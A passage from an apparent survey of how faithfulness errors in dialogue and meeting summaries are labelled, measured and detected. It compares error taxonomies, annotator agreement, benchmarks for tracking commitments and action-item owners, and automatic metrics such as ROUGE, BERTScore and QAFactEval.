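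The error in "Tom has sent the budget" is the hardest to label. FRANK lists time and modality among the circumstances of an event, but the mistake is in the verb, which belongs to the predicate. Later adaptations of FRANK's categories favoured the predicate. The program by Gao and colleagues classes tense and modality errors as predicate errors, and Zhu and colleagues adapted an automatic detector by mapping auxiliary verbs, such as "will" and "has", to predicate errors. Wang and colleagues have no category for tense, so their annotators could choose particulars because the timing is wrong, negation because the summary treats an unconfirmed event as settled, or hallucination because nobody reported sending anything.

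In DIAL-SUMMER, the choice of label affects the headline figure, because changed meaning counts as a hallucination and viewpoint distortion does not. A summary that reports a promise as a completed act fits both labels. It changes the meaning, and Ramnath and colleagues define viewpoint distortion to include assuming that something a speaker said they "will do" did actually happen. Two careful annotators could therefore notice the same mistake but disagree on whether the summary contains a hallucination.

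### What the annotator compares the summary with

CONFIT's definitions compare a summary with the human-written reference, while the other four schemes compare it with the source. Suppose the reference for the budget meeting is "Tom will send the budget by Friday". It doesn't mention whether Lena can send the budget, so "Lena can send the budget herself" doesn't drop a "not" from the reference. Read literally, CONFIT's definition of redundant information fits this sentence better than its definition of negation. "Lena will have the figures on Thursday" would also be labelled redundant information, even though it is true. "Tom has sent the budget" would get a second label, missing information, because it leaves out Friday.

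CONFIT's annotators also had the dialogues and may not have applied the definitions literally. That probably made their labels more sensible, but it also makes it harder to know what standard the published rates reflect.

Wang and colleagues object that a reference can't represent a whole dialogue. They found errors in SAMSum's references, which they attribute to one person writing each reference and nobody verifying it. Some of these errors are typing mistakes, which machine summaries rarely contain.

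CONFIT compares summaries with the reference, so it also counts omissions. These were the most common error it found, and Wang and colleagues don't count them, so CONFIT's total would be far higher than theirs even for identical summaries.

### Counting words, sentences or whole summaries

A four-sentence summary with one wrong name counts as one faulty summary out of one if a study counts summaries, but as one faulty sentence out of four if it counts sentences. CONFIT, Wang and colleagues, and DIAL-SUMMER report the share of summaries that contain each type of error. FRANK, TofuEval and DiaSumFact label each sentence, and those labels can also be used to calculate a rate for summaries. Gao and colleagues had students mark the faulty words and counted each marked stretch as one error.

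Pagnoni and colleagues chose to annotate individual sentences after a pilot study in which rating whole summaries on a scale produced lower agreement and didn't show where the errors were. But sentence labels can miss or double-count errors that span sentences. For example, the summary "Tom agreed to send the budget. Lena then said that she couldn't" puts the events in the wrong order, but neither sentence is false by itself. In TofuEval, Tang and colleagues didn't ask annotators to mark such errors because the task was already complex. DIAL-SUMMER's annotators do mark them, but a wrong turn sequence affects two sentences on average, so one mistake would count twice in a sentence-based error rate.

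How many labels a mistake can receive also matters. Ramnath and colleagues introduce their scheme with an example in which a person who has Peacock but not Netflix asks an assistant for fun shows to watch. In one sentence of the summary, the assistant suggests "Brooklyn 90" and "Young Sheldon" on Peacock. The first title should be "Brooklyn 99", and the assistant had suggested the second for Netflix. The sentence also contributes to the summary's wrong ordering of the turns. It therefore has three labels, which a reader could report as one faulty sentence or three errors. Such sentences seem to be unusual in practice, since Zhu and colleagues found an average of 1.14 errors per faulty sentence in their chat and meeting summaries.

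A single mistake can also have two aspects. "Lena will send the budget by Friday" names the wrong speaker and gives Lena a promise she didn't make. FRANK, TofuEval and DIAL-SUMMER allow several labels for a sentence or summary, so a scheme built the same way could record both aspects. Gao and colleagues had students assign a category to each marked stretch of words, and here the only wrong word is "Lena". A count of those categories would include the wrong name but miss the false promise, unless the researchers asked a separate question about commitments.

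Majority voting can also under-represent the errors that people find hardest to classify. When all three of FRANK's annotators chose different categories for an error, Pagnoni and colleagues left those labels out of their analysis of error types. That is reasonable for finding a system's main weaknesses.

### The dispute over "contradiction"

Ramnath and colleagues criticise TofuEval's contradiction category as largely unclear because a sentence with any other error, such as a wrong entity or tense, could also count as contradicting the source. They are right if "contradiction" is defined loosely. For example, "Tom has sent the budget" conflicts with a transcript in which he has only promised to send it.

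TofuEval's full definition of a contradiction is narrower, however. The summary must wrongly add or drop a negation, or use a word that means the opposite of the original. "Tom has sent the budget" does neither, so it is only a tense error. "Lena will send the budget by Friday" is less clear because it assigns Tom's action to Lena, which is mis-referencing, but also reverses her statement that she can't send it. The objection therefore applies to the Lena sentence, but to fewer cases than Ramnath and colleagues suggest. TofuEval's annotators could at least give such a sentence both labels.

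Ramnath and colleagues aim for mutually exclusive categories. Their broad category of changed meaning partly achieves this, because annotators don't have to choose between negation, tense and modality. But changed meaning overlaps with viewpoint distortion, so the scheme still has unclear boundaries.

Broad categories can be the better choice when annotators can't apply finer ones consistently. In TofuEval, Tang and colleagues merged "marginal" and "irrelevant" topics because people used the two labels interchangeably. They also reduced a five-point rating of relevance to two levels. Even then, annotators' agreement on relevance was only 0.25 for interviews and 0.37 for council meetings, so merging categories doesn't guarantee agreement.

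It also discards information, since nobody can recover the number of false promises from a count of changed meanings without rereading the summaries. Gao and colleagues divide predicate errors into subtypes, which lets a researcher report the subtypes where they are reliable and the broader category where they aren't. For meetings, it would make sense to divide entity errors into people and things in the same way.

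### How far annotators agree

The table gives the agreement figures for three of the datasets. All are versions of kappa, calculated before the researchers resolved disagreements.

| Dataset and material | Annotators | Is there an error? | Which type? | How disagreements ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK: news articles | Three crowd workers per sentence, each of whom had passed a test | 0.58 | 0.39 | Majority vote |
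| TofuEval: broadcast interviews and council meetings | Professional linguistic annotators; linguist co-authors for the types | 0.42 for interviews, 0.34 for councils | 0.78 | Authors removed false alarms; majority vote on types |
| DiaSumFact: SAMSum chats and short QMSum excerpts | Six pairs of students, nine of the 12 studying for doctorates in language processing | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.25 to 0.44 | Each pair discussed them with one of the researchers |

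TofuEval's 0.78 is much higher than the other figures for error types, but its annotators had an easier task. They had helped devise the categories and had calibrated their judgements over several trial rounds, and they classified only sentences that other people had already flagged and explained. The figure shows that experts can apply the scheme consistently once someone has found and explained the error, but not that two people reading a transcript independently would choose the same label.

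FRANK's workers needed no linguistic knowledge and had to find the errors themselves. The agreement score of 0.39 covers only sentences that all three workers had judged faulty, so it measures only how far they agreed on the error's category. On those sentences, 73.9% of workers agreed with the majority category.

The majority label from three annotators can be good even when each annotator makes mistakes. Pagnoni and colleagues compared the majority's labels with those of one expert on 201 items and found a kappa of 0.86. They contrast this with an earlier study of news by Falke and colleagues, in which three crowd workers reached 0.65 against experts and groups of more than nine reached at most 0.74. Breaking the question into categories may have made people more careful about whether there was an error, as Pagnoni and colleagues believe, and their qualification test probably helped too.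 The comparison uses few items and a single expert, and news articles don't have dialogue's difficulty of working out who said what.

For dialogue, the figures from Zhu and colleagues are the most informative, because the two students in each pair searched for errors and classified them independently. Agreement across the six pairs averaged 0.49 on whether a sentence contained an error and 0.33 when the type also had to match. The pair that agreed most on the first question, at 0.59, seems to have reached only 0.31 on the second, if the paper lists the pairs in the same order both times. Agreement on which sentences contain errors evidently doesn't ensure agreement on the type of error.

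After discussion, the pairs agreed on 99.7% of sentences. This produced a usable set of labels, but it doesn't show that the labels were obvious, because a researcher took part in every discussion and people may defer to someone who knows the scheme better.

Other groups limited disagreement in different ways. Wang and colleagues used a third annotator to settle disputes, partly because Falke and colleagues had found that annotators needed at least 12 judgements per item to reach an agreement of 0.75. The third annotator saw the first two verdicts, so the decision wasn't independent. DIAL-SUMMER's two annotators were full-time staff experienced in analysing dialogue summaries, and the authors broke their ties. Gao and colleagues had only one student judge each summary, so agreement couldn't be measured.

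Annotators can understand an error the same way and still label it differently. In TofuEval, Tang and colleagues compared the explanations that two annotators wrote when both had flagged the same sentence, and over 95% were equivalent in meaning. Annotators differ more on whether a flaw is serious enough to count, and probably on which category it belongs to. For benchmarks of speaker errors, a short written explanation such as "Tom promised this, not Lena" may therefore be more useful than a label, because it is clear under any scheme.

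### Are speaker errors easier to label?

Annotators probably agree more often on speaker errors than on unsupported inferences or shifts of meaning, because the transcript names the speaker of each turn and they can look up who said "I'll send it". They can't check an inference like "Lena will send Tom the figures" this way, and have to decide how much a reader may reasonably conclude. With shifts of meaning, they may disagree about whether a small change of wording matters in a given summary.

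The evidence doesn't confirm this expectation. The kappas in the table combine all error types, so they can't show which types caused the disagreement. In their study of whole meetings, Kirstein and colleagues found lower agreement on coreference than on most other types. But their coreference category mixes speaker errors with other wrong references, and their scheme has no category for inferences or shifts of meaning to compare it with.

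Annotators probably also agree less on longer dialogues. In a two-person chat, checking a name takes seconds. In a meeting with hundreds of turns, an annotator has to find the right turn, and two people may settle on different ones. Someone who stops at Tom's early "I could" may accept a summary in which he offers to send the budget without conditions, while someone who reads on will see that his offer depended on something he lacked. Checking whether "the team" made a decision is harder still, because people can reasonably disagree over whether silence meant consent.

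Separate kappas for each type would help, but they need careful reading because kappa falls when a category is rare. Imagine that two people label 100 summaries. Each marks 40 for wrong references, and they agree on 38 of them. They also agree that 58 have no such error, so their raw agreement is 96%. Chance would produce 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and

κ = (0.96 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.92

Now suppose each annotator marks four of the 100 summaries as having a negation error, and only two of these are the same. They also agree that 94 have none, so raw agreement is again 96%. Chance agreement is now 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923, so kappa is only 0.48.

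In both cases, the two annotators disagree on four summaries. Labels for wrong references could therefore appear more reliable than labels for negation errors simply because wrong references are more common. A study comparing the two should also report the share of errors marked by one annotator that the other also marked. Here that would be 95% for wrong references and 50% for negations, which at least makes clear that the second figure depends on four summaries.

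### A scheme from 2026 with no category for speakers

General categories remain in use despite the schemes designed for dialogue. *Don't Scroll Back* (Min and Song, 2026) tests systems that summarise the latest few minutes of a long-running conversation, using selected earlier messages as memory. Its 35 conversations include 15 from workplaces, where a missing message may well explain who agreed to do what. Min and Song used a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to split each summary sentence into atomic facts (claims that can be checked one at a time) and check each one. Faithfulness is the share of these facts that the model labelled as supported.

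Min and Song's fact-checking prompt offers nine categories: no error, out-of-context, entity, predicate, circumstantial, grammatical, coreference, linking and other. None is specific to speakers, negation, tense or promises. The seven named error types closely match FRANK's, and the definition of an entity error is almost word for word the same. But elsewhere Min and Song draw on CONFIT and other dialogue schemes to define what context a summary might lack, and their prompt for finding missing context mentions task owners.

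Splitting sentences into facts also changes which errors fall into each category. The prompt has the model replace pronouns with the names they refer to in the summary. "Lena will get the figures and she will send the budget" would become two facts, "Lena will get the figures" and "Lena will send the budget". The second contains no pronoun, so an error that FRANK's annotators might have labelled as coreference would now be an entity error. With one of its two facts wrong, the summary would score 50%. If the model made the sending and its recipient separate facts, the same wrong name could count twice.

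The model also checks summaries against less text than usual. It checks summaries written with a memory against that memory and the latest messages. For summaries written from the full history, it uses only the 50 passages that a keyword search ranks highest for each fact. If the search misses the message in which Tom accepted the task, the model may mark a summary as unfaithful even though it correctly names him.

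A wrong owner should lower the overall score whichever category the model picks, so these choices don't invalidate the score. When Qwen3.5-4B wrote the summaries with Min and Song's proposed memory method, about 17% of the facts in the workplace summaries failed the check, but their categories can't separate the facts among these that gave a task to the wrong colleague from those that named the wrong document.

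## How are decisions, promises and action-item owners checked?

Evaluators can treat each commitment as a record and check each part separately, instead of using general error categories. Five parts cover most of what a reader needs: the owner, the action, the deadline, the firmness (whether somebody suggested, offered or promised it) and the status (open, done or withdrawn).

By the end of the budget meeting, Tom has promised to send the council the budget by Friday, and the promise is open. Any one of the five parts can be wrong while the other four are right:

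| Part | Summary with only this part wrong | General category that would record it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "Lena will send the council the budget by Friday" | Entity in FRANK, wrong reference in CONFIT, speaker misattribution in DIAL-SUMMER |
| Act | "Tom will present the budget to the council by Friday" | Predicate in FRANK, changed meaning in DIAL-SUMMER, nothing obvious in CONFIT |
| Deadline | "Tom will send the council the budget by Thursday" | Circumstance in FRANK and CONFIT |
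| Firmness | "Tom might send the council the budget by Friday" | Modality in CONFIT, circumstance in FRANK |
| Status | "Tom has sent the council the budget that was due by Friday" | Tense in CONFIT, circumstance or predicate in FRANK |

Every one of these errors fits some general category, though none of the categories is reserved for promises.

Some cases are harder to classify. "Tom offered to send the budget" weakens his promise through the verb, so an annotator might call it a predicate error rather than a modality error. If Priya later says, "Actually, the council has cancelled, so leave it," the summary "Tom will send the budget by Friday" gives the task the wrong status, because she has withdrawn it. A program that looks only for a supporting sentence will still find one in Tom's last turn. The closest general category is Wang and colleagues' broad version of negation, which covers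 events that the dialogue contradicts or leaves unconfirmed.

The deadline is ambiguous even in the original meeting. Most people would conclude that Tom accepted Priya's date, but a strict annotator could leave the deadline field blank because Tom never says "Friday".

Averaging the scores for each part would be a mistake. If the task is Tom's, "Lena will send the council the budget by Friday" gets four of the five parts right and would score 80%, but Tom would see no task for himself and the budget might never be sent.

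### Finding tasks and decisions in real meetings

Very little work scores decisions, promises and action-item owners in recordings of real meetings. Most related work deals with an earlier step, finding the talk that contains a task or decision. In *Detecting and Summarizing Action Items in Multi-Party Dialogue*, Purver, Dowding and colleagues (2007) first looked for the stretches in which people propose, discuss and commit to a task, then extracted the phrases that best describe it. They found these stretches hard to detect, though knowledge of the dialogue's structure helped.

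One obstacle is the small amount of labelled material. *Meeting Action Item Detection with Regularized Context Modeling* (2023) counts 381 action items in 101 annotated AMI meetings, fewer than four a meeting on average, and only 18 ICSI meetings annotated this way. It adds a corpus of 424 Chinese meetings in which annotators marked whether each sentence contains information about an action item. A detector trained on such labels is correct if it flags "OK, then I'll send it", even if it doesn't identify who "I" is or what "it" refers to.

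*Meeting Decision Tracker* (2022) handles those words in a separate step. It uses recorded client meetings from Japanese banking, finance and insurance, in which three annotators labelled each utterance as a decision or not. A second program then rewrites each decision so that it makes sense out of context. For Tom's last turn, the program would have to produce something like "Tom will send the council the budget", and could make a speaker error in doing so.

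Under the guidelines in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting minutes, annotators must mark a statement as unsupported if it reports a decision that was only proposed in the meeting. They judge separately whether the person who wrote the reference minutes thought the fact worth recording, so a true statement about a minor promise doesn't count as false merely because the reference omits it. The study also used a language model as a judge, which was more lenient than the annotators. On items where the two annotators agreed, 87% to 94% of the model's mistakes were accepting too much. Those figures cover more than decisions, but a judge that accepts too much can let a proposal pass as a decision.

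Checking action items also requires separating tasks from reminders. In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026), a language model lists the decisions and other content that summaries are checked against. An automated audit demoted some action items because they were milestones, policy reminders or schedule changes, such as "The council meets on Friday", rather than follow-up work with an owner. People reviewed the lists for only 22 private items, and not for the city council meetings or White House press briefings.

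Two other benchmarks are related. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can fill in a given set of fields. In one example, the model must extract the technical decisions and assigned action items from an AMI meeting with five people and 1,675 utterances. The transcript identifies speakers by codes such as MEE068, so a correct answer can identify an owner only by code unless someone says a name aloud. *DecisionTraceBench* (2026) is about tracking decision-critical information in spoken conversations among several people, and uses recordings of people performing conversations for the benchmark.

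### Owners in invented companies

A real meeting has no official list of who took on what, so annotators have to make one. The notetaking company Otter.ai avoided this problem by inventing the meetings in its OSynth dataset. Porada and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 create 160 organisations, each with staff, projects and weekly plans of what people would decide and which tasks would open or close. The model then wrote matching meetings, emails and slides, and a speech synthesiser read the meetings aloud. OSynth contains 2,126 meetings and 570 hours of audio, with a list of true action items for each meeting.

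The researchers tested two systems on 238 of these meetings, from 15 organisations. One combined OpenAI models, with GPT-5.5 writing the notes, and the other combined Gemini models. Each system transcribed the audio, separated the speakers and listed the action items with an owner for each. It did this three times, with more information each time. The last run added a voice sample for each person and workplace documents, including a staff list.

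| System | How the researchers scored the owner | Audio alone | With the system's own notes on earlier meetings | With voice samples and workplace documents as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial credit | 0.485 | 0.504 | 0.690 |
| Gemini | Exact match | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.630 |

We can't rank the two systems from these rows because their answers were scored differently. If the owner is Devon Ashby, the answer "Devon" can get credit under the OpenAI system's scoring but gets none under Gemini's. People in meetings seldom use surnames, so a system with only the audio may identify the right person and still fail an exact match. Gemini's 0.069 could mean that it rarely identified owners, or that it identified many of them but gave only their first names.

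The change within each row is more informative. Notes on earlier meetings hardly help, perhaps because they repeat the system's own wrong names. In one meeting, the OpenAI system assigned Devon Ashby's task to "Bevan" when it had only the audio, and to "Devin" when it also had its earlier notes. It wrote "Devon Ashby" only when it had the voice samples and documents.

A colleague could probably guess who "Bevan" is. In another meeting, the system assigned Darren's task to "Ryan", but nobody present had that name, so no reader could correct the error. It would be worst for a team if the system assigned a task to a real colleague who never accepted it, because that person might duplicate the work or have to explain why it isn't done. The accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases.

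An experiment on an earlier set of 50 meetings suggests that not knowing people's names causes much of the difficulty in identifying owners. With its earlier notes, the OpenAI system scored 0.524 for owners. Voice samples raised this to 0.698, workplace documents alone to 0.752, and both together to 0.792. A pipeline built from open-source speech tools gained more on 27 meetings. Its owner score rose from 0.012 with audio alone to 0.465 with all the extra material, even though its word error rate also rose, from 56% to 64%.

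A system with a staff list can still confuse two people on it. Even with everyone's name and voice, the OpenAI system scored 0.690, missing almost a third of the available credit. This is the more worrying score for an office that already gives its assistant this information.

OSynth covers owners better than the other four parts of a commitment. Systems had to describe each task and name its owner, but had no field for deadline, firmness or status. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how completely and concretely each description captured the commitment, and the OpenAI system's average rose from 3.49 to 3.96. A missing deadline might lower that rating, but so might a vague verb. If Tom said only "I could" and a system listed "Tom: send the budget", the owner would be right, but no separate score would record the false promise.

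### A faithfulness score that leaves out the owner

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated the faithfulness of each summary. For the OpenAI system, this rating rose only from 3.10 to 3.40 on a five-point scale, while its owner score rose by 0.20. Porada and colleagues conclude that such ratings understate the gains found by exact comparison.

However, the comparison doesn't show whether a judge could detect wrong owners if told to check them. The researchers told this judge to check events, decisions, action items and deadlines, but to ignore who said what and treat names as mere tags. A summary that assigned every task to the wrong person could still score 5. The rise from 3.10 to 3.40 therefore reflects other improvements, such as corrected product names.

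The judge's instructions leave attribution to another measure, which records how often a system gives the same person the same name from one meeting to the next. That measure covers the naming of voices, not the content of summaries. If an engineer raised an objection and the summary credited it to her manager, neither measure would detect the error. The owner score would also miss it, because an objection is not a task.

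On the 50-meeting set, the Gemini system's owner score rose from 0.101 to 0.666, but its faithfulness rating fell from 3.02 to 2.88. The researchers attribute the fall to the judge penalising summaries that spell out full names, even though it was instructed to accept them. The ratings also depend heavily on which model is the judge. Given the same instructions, a Qwen model rated the OpenAI system's best-informed summaries 4.43 on average, while Claude rated them 3.40.

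### What synthetic meetings can show

Synthetic meetings are good for controlled comparisons. Researchers can give a system the same meeting with and without a staff list and attribute any difference in the output to the list. They can also use ordinary names and keep them constant over weeks of meetings, which the anonymised corpora don't allow.

Synthetic meetings are weaker evidence of how often assistants go wrong at work. To make the meetings less tidy, one language model repeatedly revised each transcript while another tried to tell it from an AMI excerpt. Twenty-four people who work in meeting transcription then compared real and synthetic excerpts. They identified the synthetic one in 56.3% of 378 trials, compared with 79.6% of 54 trials for cruder imitations. Guessing would give 50%, so the imitation is good though not perfect. But the excerpts were only 150 to 300 words long, which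 is enough to judge whether talk sounds natural but too short to judge whether a group hands out work over half an hour as real colleagues do.

The revision also deliberately removed recaps at the end of meetings. Some real meetings end with someone reading out who will do what, and a system could score better on those. However, the synthetic emails and slides contain no typing errors, which makes that material too easy.

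The list of true action items may also be unreliable, because a language model extracted each meeting's decisions and tasks from the revised transcript. People in the realism study answered questions about the transcripts, not about those lists. If the model recorded an offer as a promise, a system that correctly treated it as an offer would lose marks.

Porada and colleagues tested the Gemini system on eight real AMI meetings, where adding notes on earlier meetings raised its faithfulness rating from 3.50 to 3.63. They didn't score owners there, because AMI has no equivalent of OSynth's underlying record. They don't claim that their figures carry over to natural recordings.

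### An agent's promise to a customer

Customer support conversations have a simpler structure than meetings, and annotators have checked their summaries directly for misstated promises. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that writes notes while a support agent deals with a customer by chat, phone or email. Annotators compare the notes with the conversation and judge, among other things, whether the summary correctly interprets the promise the agent made and whether it leaves out any promises. If the summary misinterprets a promise, they write down the inaccurate promise.

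A language-model judge, GPT-4o, answers similar questions under a narrower definition. A commitment is something that the agent promises to do after the conversation, such as calling the customer back. An action doesn't count if the agent finishes it during the conversation, or offers it but the customer no longer needs it.

The study doesn't report how often summaries misstated a promise. It combines answers about promises with answers about the customer's problem and the agent's other actions into one truthfulness score. Annotators gave notes from an earlier version of the system 0.917 in English, 0.904 in Spanish and 0.875 in French. Notes that the agents wrote themselves scored lower, from 0.775 to 0.825, so human notes are not necessarily more reliable. GPT-4o gave what appears to be the same earlier version a much higher score, 0.995, but on a different sample of cases.

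The study reports how well evaluators noticed promises missing from a summary. An expert auditor decided the correct answers for 522 cases. GPT-4o and the majority vote of three annotators each agreed with the expert in 96.5% of judgements on this question. But GPT-4o found only 58.3% of the faults, and 38.9% of its warnings were correct. Both figures were 33.3% for the annotators. These rates fit a total of 12 faulty summaries, of which GPT-4o would have found seven while raising 11 false alarms, and the annotators four while raising eight. With so few faults, the comparison can't establish which is better.

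The instructions also require GPT-4o, the judge, to answer that a summary captures the agent's promises if the summary mentions none. Read literally, this rule passes a summary that omits the only promise in the conversation. It may have been meant for conversations that contain no promise.

Wu and colleagues check ownership less strictly. They ask GPT-4o whether the summary assigns roles such as guest, host and agent correctly, but tell it to disregard names. Complex cases pass through several agents. If one agent promised to call back and the summary attributed the promise to a colleague in the same role, the roles would still be correct.

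Wu and colleagues also found that Spanish summaries captured fewer of the agents' solutions, which they attribute to verb forms. For example, only the ending distinguishes "enviaré" ("I will send") from the less firm "enviaría" ("I would send").

### Following a promise to its outcome

A summary can report a promise correctly but be out of date a few days later. In *Taking the Pulse of Enterprise Workflows*, Ding, Ai and colleagues (2026) therefore follow promises through the rest of a project. Their benchmark, PULSE, draws on 30 synthetic software projects with chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and pull requests (proposed changes to code). It contains 2,017 commitments, 1,448 from chats and 569 from meetings.

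A program finds promises by searching for first-person phrases such as "I'll", "I will" or "I can take", and records the speaker as the owner. It then discards promises whose speaker it can't identify, promises merely to keep someone informed, and promises with no document, code change or bug fix that could show whether the person kept them. The last rule removed 4,913 sentences.

This method reliably identifies the owners of explicit promises but misses many others. If Priya said "Tom, please send the budget" and Tom said "Sure", the program would find no first-person promise. It would probably also reject what Tom actually said, because it requires at least two content words after the opening phrase and "send it" seems to have only one. It treats "I can take that" as being as firm as "I will do that", so it groups offers with promises.

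To decide whether someone has kept a promise, the program mainly compares words. For a promise x and the title and summary of a later pull request y, it calculates

overlap = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

where W is the set of content words in a text. An overlap of at least 0.34 closes the promise if the same person made the pull request. "Handle the integration" has two content words, so a later pull request that shares just the word "integration" reaches 0.5 and closes it. That is a low bar, and some promises may count as kept when the person did something else. The reverse can also happen, since a colleague's pull request doesn't close the promise under this rule.

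The test is stricter for promises made while people review a document. In one meeting, George Miller says he'll add details of the industries that a partnership plan targets. When a new version of the document appears three days later, GPT-4o compares it with the old one and finds the details still missing, so the promise stays open. "George has updated the document" might be true, but a reader would wrongly assume he had kept his promise.

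By the end of the projects, 1,456 of the 2,017 commitments are closed and 561 are open. No rule covers the withdrawal of a commitment, so if Priya told Tom to forget the budget, his promise would stay open permanently.

PULSE tests later understanding, not the faithfulness of meeting summaries. Most of its 1,573 questions call for a list, such as the promises an employee still has open on a given date. One type calls for a short account of what a project has achieved and what remains, but the researchers only compare that account with a reference and don't check who promised what.

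The results are still relevant to status errors. Under several conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about unfinished business, including promises and blocked code changes. The researchers scored its lists with F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed.

| What the model received | F1 on unfinished business |
|---|---|
| Tools for searching the project history | 21.6 |
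| The whole history up to the date | 50.2 |
| Only the documents and messages needed for the answer | 67.2 |
| The same evidence with the computed status of each item | 78.1 |

The model's largest difficulty is finding the evidence, but it also misreads evidence it is given. In one example, an employee had promised to handle an integration and lead a data pipeline update, but only the integration was done. Given exactly the relevant evidence, the model listed both as completed. This recent model made the same mistake as in "Tom has sent the budget".

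The status of a promise also depends on what the person asking has seen. In another project, Emma Garcia takes part in the chat where Hannah Garcia makes a promise, but not in the later work that fulfils it, so the promise still looks open from the documents Emma has seen. Even when Ding and colleagues gave the model the computed status, it scored only 65.8 on questions about such differences between one person's view and the team's.

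The projects follow fixed workflows, so their promises are more clear-cut than those made in a real office. Ding and colleagues leave implicit commitments and unclear ownership to future benchmarks. Both appear in the first two turns of the budget meeting, where Priya asks whether "someone" can send the budget and Tom replies that he could.

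## How well do overlap, entailment and question-answering metrics catch attribution errors?

Checking every owner and promise by hand takes time, so researchers have often relied on automatic metrics that give each summary a single score. ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore compare wording. Entailment metrics check each statement for supporting text, and question-answering metrics generate questions and compare the answers. All of them can miss a changed name, though for different reasons. Most of the evidence comes from SAMSum's short chats, with smaller tests on meetings and parliamentary debates.

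### Counting shared words

For ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, a program counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference, divides the count by the length of the summary to get precision (P), and divides it by the length of the reference to get recall (R). It then combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Tom will send the budget by Friday". The false summary "Lena will send the budget by Friday" shares six of its seven words with the reference, so ROUGE-1 precision and recall are both 6/7 and F1 is 0.86. The accurate summary "Tom agreed to email the budget before the weekend" shares only "Tom", "the" and "budget", which are three of its nine words and three of the reference's seven, so F1 is 0.38. ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in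 both texts.

| Summary | Is it sound? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom will not send the budget by Friday" | No | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| "Lena will send the budget by Friday" | No | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| "Tom has sent the budget" | No | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "Tom agreed to email the budget before the weekend" | Yes | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The accurate summary scores lowest on both measures, and the one that turns Tom's promise into a refusal has the highest ROUGE-1. The result can be even worse when a summary mentions two people. If the reference is "Lena will get the figures and Tom will send the budget", a summary that swaps the names has the same words, so its ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.00 and its ROUGE-2 drops only to 0.90.

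*DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022) includes a SAMSum chat in which Kurt asks Ola to call him. BART's summary has Kurt calling Ola, but it scores 0.69 on ROUGE-1, well above BART's average of 0.53 over a sample of 100 chats.

### Comparing words by meaning or probability

BERTScore was designed to tolerate paraphrase. It uses the language model BERT to represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, so "email" and "send" get similar lists. To calculate precision, BERTScore pairs each word of the summary with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities. It calculates recall the same way, starting from the reference's words, and combines the two scores as ROUGE does.

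In the false summary, "Lena" will probably pair with "Tom", since both are first names in the same position. If the similarity between them were 0.6 and every other word matched perfectly, precision would be (6 + 0.6) / 7 = 0.94. Comparing the summary directly with the source instead doesn't solve the problem, because "Lena" can pair with her name in the transcript.

BARTScore uses the probability of the wording. The program gives BART the source and calculates how likely BART would be to write the summary, word by word:

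score = (1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, source)

Here n is the number of words and wᵢ is the i-th word. The score is negative, and closer to zero is better. Suppose BART gives each word of "Tom will send the budget by Friday" a probability of 0.5, which makes the score −0.69. If the false summary replaces "Tom" with "Lena", which has a probability of 0.05, and the other words' probabilities stay the same, it scores −1.02.

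That difference looks large enough to use in a short summary, but it shrinks as the summary grows. In a 322-word summary, the average length of an AMI reference, the same wrong name would lower the score by only 0.007. An unusual but correct word with a probability of 0.05 would lower it just as much. BART may also assign "Lena" a fairly high probability, because Tom has just suggested her for the job.

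### Looking for supporting text

A text entails a statement if a reader of the text would conclude that the statement is true. Entailment metrics use a model trained, mostly on ordinary prose, to recognise this relation.

SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and has the model score every pair. Its simplest version takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages them. This works badly when the evidence is spread over several turns. "Tom will send the budget by Friday" draws on both Priya's question and Tom's last turn, so no single sentence entails it, and this accurate summary could score as poorly as the one that names Lena.

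AlignScore uses a model trained on several related tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. It compares each summary sentence with longer stretches of the source, about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and again keeps the best match. The whole budget meeting fits into one stretch, so the model can connect Tom's reply with Priya's request. An AMI meeting fills roughly 20 stretches, and a request and its answer may well fall into different ones.

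Keeping only the best match also hides withdrawn promises, because a later stretch that contradicts the promise has no effect on the score.

Two older entailment metrics work differently. FactCC classifies each summary sentence against the whole source, and its score is the share of sentences that pass. DAE checks grammatical links between words, such as the one between "send" and its subject. In principle, this makes it well suited to attribution, because the error is in the link between "send" and "Lena".

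### Generating questions from the summary

Question-answering metrics come closest to what a careful reader would do. Zhu and colleagues describe how QAFactEval works:

1. The program picks out names and noun phrases from the summary, such as "Lena", "the budget" and "Friday".
2. For each one, a model writes a question to which it is the answer. For "Lena", this could be "Who will send the budget by Friday?"
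3. A second model answers the question from the source. A good one should answer "Tom".
4. Another model scores how similar the two answers are.
5. The program combines these scores into a judgement of the summary.

The first question exposes the error, but the other two may not. "What will Lena send by Friday?" assumes that Lena is the sender, and a model will probably answer "the budget" anyway. The question about the deadline has the same flaw. Averaging one mismatch with two matches would hide much of the problem. Zhu and colleagues avoided this in their tests by reporting an error whenever any single similarity fell below a threshold.

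A correct summary can also fail, because the answering model usually learns from documents, in which people appear by name, and might answer "I" instead of "Tom". The program can miss errors in the verb because it generates questions only about names and noun phrases. If a summary wrongly says "Tom has sent the budget", the program would ask who has sent the budget and what Tom has sent. The answers "Tom" and "the budget" would both match, although Tom has sent nothing.

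SummaC, AlignScore and QAFactEval all rely on models built for a narrow task, and TofuEval compares metrics of this kind with general language models.

### A debate about doughnuts

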